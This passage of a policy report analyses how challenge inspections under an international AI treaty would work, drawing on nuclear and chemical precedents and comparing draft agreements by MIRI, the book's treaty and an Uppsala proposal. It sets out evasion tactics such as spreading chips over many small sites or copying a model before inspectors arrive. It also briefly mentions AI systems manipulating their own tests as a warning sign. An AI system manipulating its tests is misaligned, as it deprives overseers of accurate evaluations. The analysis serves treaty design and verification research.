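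By June 2026 Iran was still not engaging with the IAEA on the old questions, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). New questions had become more urgent. The agency could no longer verify about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the Board's November meeting. They had never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the bombing started. The agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

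### The cases compared

| Case | Flag | Wait for access | What inspectors found | Cost | Doubt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992–93 | Mismatched plutonium, satellite images | Special inspection refused | Nothing new | Notice of withdrawal from the treaty | Rose |
| Kumchang-ri, 1999–2000 | Huge excavation | 5 months | Empty tunnels | Potato project, perhaps extra food aid | Fell for the site, not the country |
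| Iraq, 2002–03 | Missing records, intelligence tips | Almost none | No weapons of mass destruction | Large inspection force, threat of war | Fell too little to prevent war |
| Iran, from 2018 | Public accusation, satellite images | 7 months for two sites | Uranium particles at three sites | Worse cooperation | Rose |

### Refusal as evidence

A refusal is evidence of guilt only to the extent that guilty states refuse more often than innocent ones. In the invented AI example, a flagged site with no convincing explanation had a 12% chance of being in breach. Suppose 80% of guilty states would refuse a visit, compared with 20% of innocent ones. A refusal then raises the chance to about 35%. If instead 60% of innocent states would refuse, the chance rises only to about 15%.

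Governments sometimes refuse inspections for reasons that have little to do with the site. North Korea held out for $300 million before showing visitors a set of empty tunnels, apparently because American suspicion had made access something it could charge for. Iran says that monitoring talks cannot proceed while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Whether or not it is hiding a weapon, a government may fear that inspectors' reports will help an enemy choose targets. A refusal under military threat is therefore weaker evidence of a breach than one in peacetime, though the missing uranium is no less dangerous.

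In 1993 the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance for denying access. It found separately that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, but it did not declare that North Korea had a hidden stock of plutonium. The procedural breach that Baker and colleagues suggest for AI agreements would similarly make refusing access a violation in itself. The finding would be accurate without anyone having to guess whether the state was hiding something, but it would not get inspectors inside, and a state facing punishment for refusing might leave the treaty.

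### Agreeing beforehand what a clean visit would prove

Kumchang-ri and Iraq suggest that finding nothing on a visit helps only if the accuser has accepted the visit beforehand as a test. The Clinton administration had tied the future of the Agreed Framework to what its team found in one set of tunnels at Kumchang-ri. In Iraq, nobody had agreed how many clean inspections would be enough, and the governments preparing for war could dismiss each one by saying that the weapons were somewhere else.

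Before inspectors set out, an AI council could write down what would resolve its suspicion. For the unlisted hall outside the provincial town, it might agree to close the case if inspectors could enter every room and found fewer than 500 AI chips.

Two cases are weak evidence for such a rule, and politics could explain both. The Clinton administration had a reason to accept good news because it wanted its agreement with North Korea to survive, whereas the governments preparing to invade Iraq were already convinced. A written test would make it more embarrassing for accusers to ignore the result, but could not force them to change their minds. The test can also be too narrow, as North Korea passed at Kumchang-ri but exploded its first nuclear device seven years later.

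### Evidence that survives a delay

Delay did less harm in Iran than it might have because uranium decays very slowly. Its main isotopes have half-lives of hundreds of millions or billions of years, while the xenon that test-ban inspectors look for has a half-life of about five days. At Varamin, the seven-month wait made little difference because the uranium particles had already survived demolition and 16 years of weather.

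Evidence can still be lost even when the material is durable. Iran removed so much of Lavisan-Shian that sampling there became useless, and North Korea could destroy the record in its fuel rods by unloading them carelessly. The bunker at Marivan was gone before anyone could inspect it. Any particles that remain show that uranium was once present, but not where it is now.

A training run leaves far fewer traces at the site than work with uranium does, so a seven-month wait could ruin an AI inspection. Outside records, such as electricity bills or a chip maker's delivery lists, may be the best substitute for uranium dust. A secretariat could get copies of these records before it sends a clarification request.

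## Inspection requests as harassment or spying

Governments that turn inspectors away often say they are guarding against abuse, and some have had reason to. Under an AI treaty, a hostile member could request an inspection to interrupt a rival's work, collect its secrets or damage its reputation with an accusation. It could also use up visits that other members need for real suspicions. The evidence for these harms is uneven. Spying under cover of inspections is well documented, but there is little evidence that members deliberately waste inspection quotas.

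### Eavesdropping in Iraq

The best-known case involves UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s and preceded UNMOVIC. Iraq often seemed to know where inspectors were going and hid evidence before they arrived. According to a press report republished by Global Policy Forum, an UNSCOM team in Baghdad began intercepting Iraqi communications in February 1996 to find out how Iraq was doing this. The United States supplied equipment, including commercial radio scanners. UNSCOM's leaders knew about this operation, and the Clinton administration confirmed it in January 1999.

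The officials who hid Iraq's weapons belonged to President Saddam Hussein's inner circle, so anyone listening in on them also learned about his security. The Arms Control Association noted reports that this information helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998.

Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, described a separate American operation unrelated to banned weapons. UNSCOM inspectors used to drive out to collect tapes from their cameras at Iraqi weapons and research sites. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, radio relays carried the pictures to Baghdad. American technicians built the relays and, according to Gellman's sources, hid antennas in them that could pick up messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. At least two of the technicians worked for the CIA. Washington did not tell Rolf Ekeus, who then headed UNSCOM, or his successor,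 Richard Butler.

American officials had considered that discovery could discredit arms inspections, but they thought discovery was unlikely. According to Gellman, an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed suspicious transmissions, and British intelligence intercepted the agent's report.

The evidence for the hidden antennas is weaker than for the first operation. Gellman relied on documents and anonymous sources. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny the story. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not say whether UNSCOM had known.

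The spying reports badly damaged UNSCOM. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) says that Butler flatly denied in early January 1999 that the inspectors helped anyone spy. After hearing about the antennas, he reportedly told an associate that, if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". Time reported that Clinton administration officials suspected the UN secretary-general's staff of leaking concerns about American spying to smear Butler. Even a partly true accusation could therefore serve another purpose. Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years after the December air strikes. It had obstructed them long before anyone reported the spying, but the reports made its objections much harder to dismiss.

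A UN panel then recommended that UNSCOM employ its own inspectors wherever possible instead of borrowing experts from governments, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Doing so might have kept the CIA's technicians away from the relays, although an intelligence service can also recruit UN employees.

An AI secretariat would face the same problem with its network taps and power sensors, particularly if only a few countries could build them. The host could insist on opening every device, but if Gellman's sources were right, Iraq's technicians had that chance and still missed the antennas.

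### Accusations that nobody could check

Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine is the most prominent recent case that critics describe as a smear. In 2022, after its full-scale invasion, Russia claimed the laboratories were developing biological weapons with American support. Ukraine and the United States said the laboratories did public health work. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so Russia called a formal meeting of the treaty's members, which ended in September without agreement. Russia then became the first country to use the treaty's complaint clause, which lets a member ask the UN Security Council to investigate.

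On 2 November 2022 the UN Security Council rejected a proposal to investigate an alleged biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia and China voted for it, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained, leaving it seven votes short of the nine it needed. UN disarmament officials had already told the Council that they knew of no such programme and that the UN had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate one.

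The vote shows that Russia persuaded very few governments, but not whether Russia believed its own claim. A smear like this does not require an inspection and may work better without one, since no inspector can then publish contrary findings. A right to quick inspections could therefore protect an innocent state from false accusations as well as expose it to them.

Russia also used the chemical treaty's clarification procedure against Germany, which had treated Alexei Navalny. On 23 September 2020, it demanded that Germany hand over its test results and clinical samples within ten days, according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*. A year later, 45 treaty members sent Russia formal questions about the poisoning, and in October 2021 Russia responded with questions for them, including some for Germany.

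This was mild harassment. Germany had to answer letters, and it did hold evidence about a Russian citizen. But the exchange let Russia, the suspected state, present itself as the accuser while giving up almost nothing. Full laboratory data could also have shown Russia how well Germany could detect the poison. A request for clarification can therefore be both an accusation and an attempt to gather intelligence.

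### Interrupted work and wasted visits

Some governments want inspections to disrupt weapons programmes. In a chapter of *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Thakur and Haru 2006), the lawyer Masahiko Asada quotes a British statement that challenge inspections should "expose, disrupt, delay or stop illegal programmes". Inspectors could disrupt a compliant site in the same way. There is no real example under the chemical treaty because nobody has ever requested a challenge inspection. Neither Iraq nor Ukraine is an example of a state requesting a visit mainly to slow a rival's work.

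The harm to an AI developer would depend on whether the chips had to stop during an inspection. If an AI chip rents for $2 an hour, stopping 100,000 of them for the 84 hours of a chemical weapons challenge inspection would cost about $17 million. A developer in a close race might mind the lost days more than the money. Inspectors can count chips and read power meters while the chips keep running, so treaty drafters could remove most of this harm by allowing a shutdown only where a check requires one.

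The claims about wasted quotas concern the Vienna Document, an agreement under which members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe exchange military information and admit one another's inspectors. A country need not accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. A single rival therefore cannot use up the quota, but three governments friendly to the inspected country could fill it in January, leaving no inspections for other countries if troops began to gather in the autumn.

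Critics say that states have used up inspection quotas with friendly visits to block other inspectors, but the evidence is thin. A friendly visit looks the same in the records as a genuine one. States also have an innocent reason to ask early, because visits go to whoever asks first. A quota that is full by spring shows that the limit is too low for the demand. Proving a plan to block other inspectors would require further evidence, such as instructions from a government.

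A shared quota would be just as vulnerable under an AI treaty. In the invented example, the secretariat could make 20 visits a year, and the stricter flag marked about 21 sites. If a few members used 8 of those visits on sites they knew to be compliant, the detection rate would fall from 52% to 31%. Dividing the visits equally among 40 members would prevent this, but each member would have only one visit every two years, even if it had good evidence against several sites.

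### Why a compliant state may refuse

A government that is complying with a treaty can have good reason to keep inspectors out, even if none of them is a spy. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model of two states, one that might arm secretly and one that monitors it. The monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement.

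The first condition sets a minimum level of access and the second a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible, even though both states would prefer one to an arms race.

The maximum depends on what each side could get by breaking the deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lasting peace is worth 100 points for the two states to share. The monitoring state could get 45 by using what it has learned against the host, and the host could get 40 by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. These total only 85, so an agreement can give both states more than they would get by breaking it. If closer inspection raises the monitoring state's figure to 65, the total is 105, and no division of 100 points will satisfy both.

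In the model, if inspections revealed only whether the host was arming, some agreement would always be possible, no matter how fast the host could arm or how much it would gain. Good enough monitoring would expose cheating at once, so the monitoring state would be no worse off than without a deal, and both states would save the cost of an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman test this against three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships because spies could watch battleships being built over years in open shipyards. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have seen how few military supplies it had. France might then have doubted that Britain could keep its promise to help against a German attack.

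In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, but later realised that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 missile treaty became possible after American officials devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's Special Security Office both hid the weapons programmes and protected him personally. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed were at sites connected with his security, and captured recordings show officials discussing the danger that inspectors posed to it. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

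Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that, without this danger, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the 2003 war. This is doubtful, because Iraq admitted UNMOVIC's teams promptly almost everywhere in the months before the war and was still invaded. Coe and Vaynman could reply that only permanent and much more intrusive inspections would have been enough to prevent the war, but the governments preparing to invade trusted their own intelligence more than the inspectors' findings.

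The maximum level of access depends on what else is at the site. A visit is less risky at a commercial data center whose owner already publishes a lot about it than at one that also runs military planning or intelligence work. A rival that learned which buildings did the military work and where their power came from would know which buildings and power sources to bomb in a war.

### A circle of doubt and demands

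Daley argues that this problem can reinforce itself when the subject is AI. A government that fears leaks restricts what inspectors may see. The restrictions leave doubt about its compliance, which opponents of the treaty in the other country use to demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which makes the first government more afraid of leaks.

Better technology does not necessarily remove the risk of spying. A series of reports on total chip use might reveal how often a developer runs experiments, and a record of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, even a very limited report could help a rival estimate when the next model would be ready. The rival can also keep the data and reanalyse it in a few years with better AI, so the host has to consider methods of analysis that don't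 exist yet.

Some of the doubts will be genuine, but Daley warns that others will come from people who want the treaty to fail and treat every conceivable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. Opponents of the test ban made this argument about the possibility of muffling an explosion.

Parts of this circle occurred in Iraq, where Washington demanded more access, Saddam resisted, and each refusal increased American suspicion. But in the missile talks, the United States dropped its demand to visit any site, and the two sides agreed on a narrower check. Daley identifies a danger for AI negotiations, but no AI agreement exists yet in which to observe how often the circle would form.

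### Separating the answer from the secrets

Daley proposes a remedy called *filterability*. Inspectors should get an answer about compliance that is technically separated from all other information in the building, and the host should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. A promise to ignore other secrets would not be enough. The sensor at the missile factory worked roughly this way, as would the neutral data center that Harack and colleagues propose, which would release only a verdict.

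Experts would first specify what each device or procedure could reveal beyond whether the facility complies. They would then test how much other information someone could learn by asking many questions or combining the answers with other data, and set limits on how long anyone may keep the records.

A system that gives inspectors only yes-or-no answers can still reveal detailed information if they can question it repeatedly. Suppose an inspector may ask only whether a data center has used more than a certain amount of computation. If the inspector can choose a new amount each time, each answer can halve the range of possibilities, and ten answers can narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. The treaty should therefore fix the amount beforehand and limit how often anyone can ask.

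Daley also wants independent teams to test proposed ways of cheating under conditions agreed in advance, disclose their funding, and publish their margins of error. The parties could then consult shared results when someone claimed to have found a fatal flaw. They would still have to agree on whom to trust with the more sensitive tests.

Daley expects filtering only to slow the circle down, because it can't control what spies and satellites learn elsewhere. The work so far has measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, and nobody has shown that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile government.

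An answer with all the details removed is also hard to challenge. At the strictest setting of the chemical inspectors' software, the chemist could not tell whether the instrument was working properly. A host wrongly found to be "over the limit" would likewise struggle to prove its innocence, and might have to reveal the secrets that the filter had protected. The parties would need to agree beforehand on how much the host must disclose in a dispute, and to whom.

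### How each safeguard can go wrong

Filtering limits what a visit reveals, while most other safeguards limit who can request or join one. Each of the others protects against some kinds of misuse but makes a different mistake more likely.

| Safeguard | Misuse it limits | Mistake it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking vote | Blatantly abusive requests | Less obvious abuse goes ahead |
| Approving vote | Harassment without wide support | A justified visit lacks votes |
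| Quota | Repeated disruption | Visits run out before a real suspicion arises |
| Evidence requirement | Baseless accusations | Accusers stay silent to protect their sources |
| Penalty for abuse | Knowingly false requests | Honest accusers fear being wrong |
| Agreed inspector list | Spies on the team | The host rejects the best experts |
| Neutral body that triggers visits | Political accusations | Its rules miss a breach or send teams after decoys |

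Under the chemical treaty, a vote to block an inspection is so hard to win that a request with a clever pretext would probably succeed. The test-ban treaty instead requires a vote to approve an inspection. This protects the accused state much better, but a real test could go uninspected if enough members preferred not to take sides.

If a request is abusive, the chemical treaty's council must consider whether the accuser should bear any of the costs. If the test-ban treaty's council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or stops an inspection for that reason, it can charge the accuser for the preparations and suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the council.

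A penalty is useful only if the council can tell a bad-faith request from an honest mistake. In the invented example, a flagged site with no convincing explanation had a 12% chance of being in breach, so an inspection requested on reasonable grounds would find nothing at least 88% of the time. If the council wrongly judged one in ten of these unsuccessful requests abusive, about 9% of honest accusers would face a penalty. The council should therefore look for evidence that the accuser lied or hid relevant facts, and not treat an inspection that finds nothing as proof of bad faith.

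The European agreement that preceded the Vienna Document required governments to give reasons for an inspection. By 1994 the members had dropped that requirement, probably because inspections had become routine, according to the chapter in Thakur and Haru. There were 21 inspections that year. Not requiring a reason suits visits that imply no accusation, but an AI treaty that neither required a reason nor set a quota would make it easy to harass a rival.

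Inspector lists give the host some control over who inspects without letting it stop an inspection. Under the chemical treaty, a member can object to an inspector in advance but cannot remove people from a team after it learns of an inspection. In 2023, Iran used its right to reject nuclear inspectors to exclude several of the most experienced ones, which shows how a host can weaken inspections while formally accepting them. One remedy would be to limit how many inspectors a state may reject in a year and require it to accept replacements with the same skills.

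Andersson Sundén and colleagues' proposal for automatic triggers removes the accuser, so no government can use a request as a public attack or has to fear retaliation for making one. But the neutral body would need protection from the members. Coe and Vaynman note that a state may doubt that such a body is impartial, or fear that a rival has penetrated it, as the United States reportedly penetrated UNSCOM. Governments could also feed it false tips, so it would need to check where a tip came from before counting it as a flag. It would also need to keep control of its own equipment.

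### Has fear of abuse done more harm than abuse?

Supporters of easier inspections argue that the fear of misuse has done more harm than misuse. They say negotiators protect their own countries from abusive visits so thoroughly that the procedures become too slow or too politically damaging to use, which benefits real violators. Their main evidence is that no challenge inspection has taken place under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997.

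In 1989 Britain proposed that the chemical weapons treaty allow short-notice visits that would carry no accusation and would only check whether a site contained something its government should have declared. Asada's chapter reports that developing countries rejected the idea because it looked too much like a challenge inspection and would have brought more inspectors to their factories. The treaty was left with routine visits to declared sites and, for other sites, very little besides challenge inspections, which carry an accusation.

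The same disagreement continued after the treaty took effect. Britain wanted challenge inspections to become fairly regular, while India compared them to entering another person's house and objected to making them routine. In 2000, South Africa suggested a technical visit as a compromise.

However, safeguards against abuse cannot explain much of the lack of inspection requests. The chemical treaty sets no quota on inspections, and a vote to block one is hard to win. The special rules for Syria gave the council no such vote, yet Trapp writes that by 2019 no member had used them to name a site for inspection. Governments preferred missions that Syria had agreed to, apparently because they feared the political risks of a formal accusation.

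Although those missions avoided the formal route, their inspectors still became involved in political disputes. Syria and Russia could influence the missions' terms, and could later attack their procedures because the members had never negotiated common rules.

Rules that protect the host during a visit may do more harm than the voting rules. Asada cites experts who think traces of chemical weapons would survive the delay of up to five days at an undeclared site, but a host could copy and erase an AI model long before then. An AI treaty with the same delay would protect the host's secrets, but the inspection would lose much of its value.

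The harm from abuse is also easy to underestimate. Iraq is only one case, but the spying reports helped to discredit the commission that knew most about Iraq's weapons, and inspectors were then absent for nearly four years. During that time, American and British intelligence agencies grew more confident in suspicions that proved false. Nobody knows how many violations governments missed elsewhere because they were afraid to request an inspection, so the claim that this fear has done more harm than abuse is unproven.

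Experience with less confrontational inspections suggests a way to reduce both harassment and spying. Nuclear inspectors regularly visit sites under the Additional Protocols without accusing anyone, and military inspections in Europe had become routine even before governments stopped having to give reasons for them. An AI treaty could likewise make visits easy to start while strictly controlling what equipment inspectors bring, what data they take away and who can see it.

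Such controls might also make governments less eager to write exceptions into their own laws. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty gives members no right to refuse. If the United States or China passed a similar law for an AI treaty, inspectors could lose access to the data centers that most worried the other side.

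## What draft AI agreements provide, and where they would fail

Several groups have written inspection rules for an AI agreement, some as full treaty articles. No government has adopted any of these texts, but they are worth reading closely because a few words can decide whether inspectors reach a suspected site.

Two of the drafts share much of their wording, and both aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters offer it as an illustration and admit that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. The second is a draft agreement published in November 2025 by a team at MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's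 *Summary* followed in May 2026.

### A limit of 16 chips

MIRI's draft requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared facility. In 2025 that much hardware cost about $500,000, and a well-funded university lab might own it. The draft also bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of those above 10²². Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

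A limit this low makes an inspector's job easier. In the hypothetical case of the unlisted hall outside a provincial town, 8,000 undeclared chips would be a breach whatever they had computed. Inspectors could establish the breach by counting the chips, without the host's logs.

But it makes undeclared sites much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest site satellites can reliably detect holds about 600 times as many chips as the limit allows. They compared eight proposals for AI agreements, including MIRI's, and concluded that the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the limit falls. Most of the eight provide for challenge inspections, but one of these, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, includes none of the methods Koopmanschap and Barten list for finding hidden sites. Its inspectors might therefore have the right to visit a hidden site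 but no way to locate it.

A violator could also put 16 chips in each of 500 buildings. Linking them to train one model would break MIRI's rules, but inspectors visiting any one building would find a lawful number of chips.

### Eight votes, or perhaps six

Under the book's treaty, a member state can request a challenge inspection on "credible information", or the new agency's analysts can prompt one. *Article III* gives the decision to a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Each has one vote, a majority can approve an inspection, and none has a veto.

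It isn't clear how large that majority must be. Article X requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which suggests 8 of the 15 members. Article III requires only a majority, with a quorum of two thirds. If six members voted for an inspection, four voted against and five abstained, the request would pass by a majority of those voting but fall two votes short of a majority of the whole council. The treaty uses the phrase "present and voting" for changes to technical limits but not for inspections, so eight is the more natural reading, and an accused state would argue for it.

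Neither article stops the accused from voting or gives the council a deadline. The chemical weapons council has 12 hours to stop a visit, and the test-ban council would have 96 hours to approve one. The book's treaty allows a vote after 24 hours without consensus, but this rule appears in a passage about technical changes, and it is unclear whether it also covers inspections.

### Could the accused veto a visit?

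Under MIRI's draft, a suspected country could block an inspection if it sat on the council. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and it needs consensus to act. The article on inspections repeats that requirement and makes no exception for a member under suspicion. The council can delegate powers to its technical staff, but each member can veto the staff's decisions, so delegation would not remove the problem.

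MIRI says these inspections follow the example of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the voting rule is nearly the reverse of that treaty's. Under the Convention, the accused state cannot vote, and blocking an inspection takes the votes of three quarters of the council.

A state outside the council has no vote, but it needs only one supporter on the council to avoid an inspection. If the hall were in a country close to either the United States or China, that one government could block the visit. Under the book's treaty, the same country would need enough supporters to keep the request below eight votes. Great-power protection probably helped to discourage challenge inspections in Syria, and MIRI's draft therefore makes such protection considerably easier to provide.

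There is a reasonable case for the veto. The draft's commentary argues that no agreement would be viable without both the United States and China, and neither seems likely to let 13 or 14 other governments send inspectors into its military data centers. A great power that lost such a vote might refuse entry. On this view, the veto does little harm because it only formalizes what would happen anyway. The two governments would also run their own verification efforts and receive everything the technical staff learned.

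But a state that refused inspectors after losing a vote would break the treaty, whereas a veto would be lawful. After a veto, the other members would have no procedural breach to punish and no agreed finding that the state had obstructed inspectors.

The veto does the most harm at undeclared sites, which only a challenge inspection is likely to reach. It does less harm at declared sites, because any training run there above 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are on site.

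A state whose inspection request was blocked could still act under MIRI's draft, which allows "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. These can include cyberattacks and military strikes. They are meant as a last resort, normally after sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The agreement's own council reviews them, but a state does not need its consent beforehand. The United States could therefore bomb a Chinese facility without China's consent, even if it needed that consent to inspect the chips inside. If the council needed consensus to condemn a strike, a member that had carried one out could also block the finding.

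The drafters could remove this imbalance by barring the accused government from voting. In a council of two, each government could then inspect the other whenever it had credible information, up to the yearly limit. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the strength of verification in 31 arms control agreements, and three of the four highest scores went to nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow. The paper attributes this to political symmetry, since both sides had the same reasons to demand thorough checks and the same ability to carry them out. The United States and China might be in a similar position, at least while neither believes it has a decisive lead.

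### Choosing the inspectors

Both drafts require the accuser and the accused to approve the inspection team, from lists that the agency or technical staff keep with the member states. If states approve these lists in advance and cannot change them after an inspection request, the rule is a sensible protection against spies. If the accused can still reject inspectors once it knows about the visit, it can reject all of them. Neither draft specifies which of these rules applies, how many names a state may refuse, or what happens if the two sides cannot agree on anyone.

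When the agency's own analysts prompt the visit, no state has made an accusation, so it is also unclear who would approve the team alongside the host. The drafters may have intended the host's approval to be enough, which would give the most control to the one party with a reason to want a weak team.

### The first 24 hours

The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a request for inspection, whereas under the chemical treaty a host can keep them out of an undeclared site for five days. During those 24 hours, officials may watch the site and inspect any vehicles or people that leave, although chemical inspectors may not search people.

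This should keep the chips in the hall, since the host would have to load them onto lorries in front of foreign officials. But the host could still send out a copy of a trained model by network cable, even while the officials searched bags at the gate.

The drafts also assume that someone can reach a site in time to watch its exits. MIRI suggests that declared facilities be within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights, but a government hiding a data center has no reason to follow that advice. Unless the agency kept staff in the region or a member had officials at a nearby embassy, the exits might go unwatched for most of the day.

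The 24 hours also start late. Under MIRI's draft, a state that receives a formal question has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 8,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in less than four days. A violator could receive the question, complete a forbidden run and copy the model before its answer was due. However, the inspection article does not require the accuser to ask first, so a government with good evidence could go straight to the council.

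### Twenty visits in each country

Both drafts allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one state's territory. This limit is more generous than the one in the earlier worked example, where 20 inspections had to cover all members. Under the drafts' limit, 40 members could in principle receive 800 inspections a year.

The limit does not depend on how many buildings there are to inspect. If a large country had 5,000 buildings that could plausibly hold more than 16 chips, 20 visits would cover 0.4% of them, while a small country with 20 such buildings could have every one inspected. If a violator used 500 buildings with 16 chips in each, inspectors would need 25 years to visit them all.

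The book's treaty allows a council majority to raise the limit on visits. MIRI's draft requires consensus, so a council member that had already received 20 visits could block the twenty-first by vetoing either the inspection itself or the change to the limit.

### Inspections without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues' June 2026 proposal, from a research event at Uppsala University, avoids the vote. A "Global AI Monitoring Network" would collect electricity grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the most important facilities routinely and other sites when the data looked wrong or a state asked. Some anomalies in computing data would trigger a challenge inspection automatically.

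The proposal is much less detailed than the other two. It has no voting rule, deadline, quota or procedure for choosing a team, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the access rules for later work. They also describe the proposal as conditional, because they ask what inspections an AI treaty would need and set aside whether governments would sign one.

Its evidence comes from a database that classifies disarmament agreements and their content, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. The 99 compliance mechanisms in the database are provisions that negotiators wrote into treaties, not inspections that anyone carried out, so a challenge procedure that nobody has used in almost thirty years would count as much as one that inspectors used every month.

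Another team at the same event, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, used these data in *Who Watches?* to study who carries out inspections. They found that treaties assign institutions 9 of the 13 challenge provisions but only 21% of all mechanisms. Challenges make up about 43% of institutions' mechanisms, compared with about 5% of those in which states inspect each other. The difference is large, even with only 13 cases. It suggests that negotiators prefer a neutral body when a visit implies an accusation, but not that neutral bodies have been better at carrying out such visits.

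The main argument for automatic triggers is that challenge rights go unused when a violator has a powerful ally. That argument rests on cases such as Syria, and a count of treaty clauses cannot support it either. The two teams also drew different conclusions from the same database. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international organisation, while Chennery and colleagues would start with governments overseeing AI developers under bilateral agreements and build an international inspectorate over the longer term.

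### What "automatic" has meant so far

Wan and colleagues include automatic inspections in their score, but they count an inspection as automatic if the other side cannot delay or reject it, even if a government chooses when and where to inspect. Including the feature therefore may not support the Uppsala design. They also chose to give it a fairly high weight, so the high scores of treaties with automatic inspections partly reflect their own judgement that the feature matters.

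Under nuclear safeguards, the IAEA carries out routine inspections on a schedule, without anyone having to request them. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), their frequency depends on the type of facility, the amount of nuclear material there and the amount passing through. An anomaly can lead to a special inspection only after officials judge that the information they have is insufficient. A rule that sent inspectors to a suspected AI site because of a remote reading alone would therefore go beyond both routine and special inspections.

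Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relies on random selection instead. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring equipment. This involves no accusation and exposes few trade secrets. But Belfield treats such visits as a distant goal, because the IAEA took more than a decade after its founding to agree on its model inspection rules. He also expects China would probably stay out. Inspectors would miss the invented hall because it is not on any list.

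In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's authority against money laundering, proposes that the US and China agree in advance on warning signs. These would include unusual growth in the use of AI chips and AI systems' attempts to manipulate their own tests. Specified development work would slow or pause when the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. This could work at a known developer but not at an undiscovered site, because nobody would know to order a pause there.

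### One hall under three designs

The unlisted hall would meet a different obstacle under each design.

| Stage | The book's treaty | MIRI's draft | Uppsala proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a visit | Credible information | Credible information | An anomaly, a state's request or a routine schedule |
| Who approves it | A majority of 15 members | Every council member, at first the United States and China | Nobody, if an automatic trigger fires |
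| Who picks the team | The agency, with approval from accuser and accused | The technical staff, with the same approvals | Not specified |
| Time allowed before entry | 24 hours from the call | 24 hours from the call | Not specified |
| Yearly limit in one state | 20 | 20 | None specified |
| Where the hall's case would probably stall | The vote, then the team | The vote | The gate |

Under the book's treaty, the missing 8,000 chips and the evasive letter from the ministry would probably count as credible information. With six votes in favour and five abstentions, the request would fail on the stricter reading of the voting rule. If two of the abstainers voted in favour instead, the next step would be the list of inspectors, and the host could cause days of delay by objecting to names on it. The quota would matter only if inspectors had already visited the country 20 times that year.

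MIRI's draft would produce the quickest inspection if the United States and China both wanted one. They might well agree to inspect a small country with no close ties to either. If the suspected facility belonged to one of them or to a friendly country, the request would fail at the vote, and the draft's team list, 24-hour provision and quota would never apply.

Under the Uppsala proposal, the rise in electricity demand and the missing chips could trigger a visit before any government had taken sides. When inspectors arrived, however, there would be no agreed deadline for the owner to let them in and no agreed rules about what they could see. Wan and colleagues think trigger-based rules would be easier to apply to AI than deep access to systems and data. But for this hall, a trigger would be of little use unless inspectors had enough access to count the chips.

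### Who would set the trigger?

When members met to decide how large an anomaly must be to trigger an inspection, they would know roughly how their own data centers compared with any proposed threshold and would bargain accordingly. If setting the threshold required consensus, either great power could insist on one so high that almost no anomaly would reach it.

Blocking a general rule is still less attractive to a government than blocking a single inspection of its own hall, because a weak trigger for inspections would also make cheating easier for its rivals.

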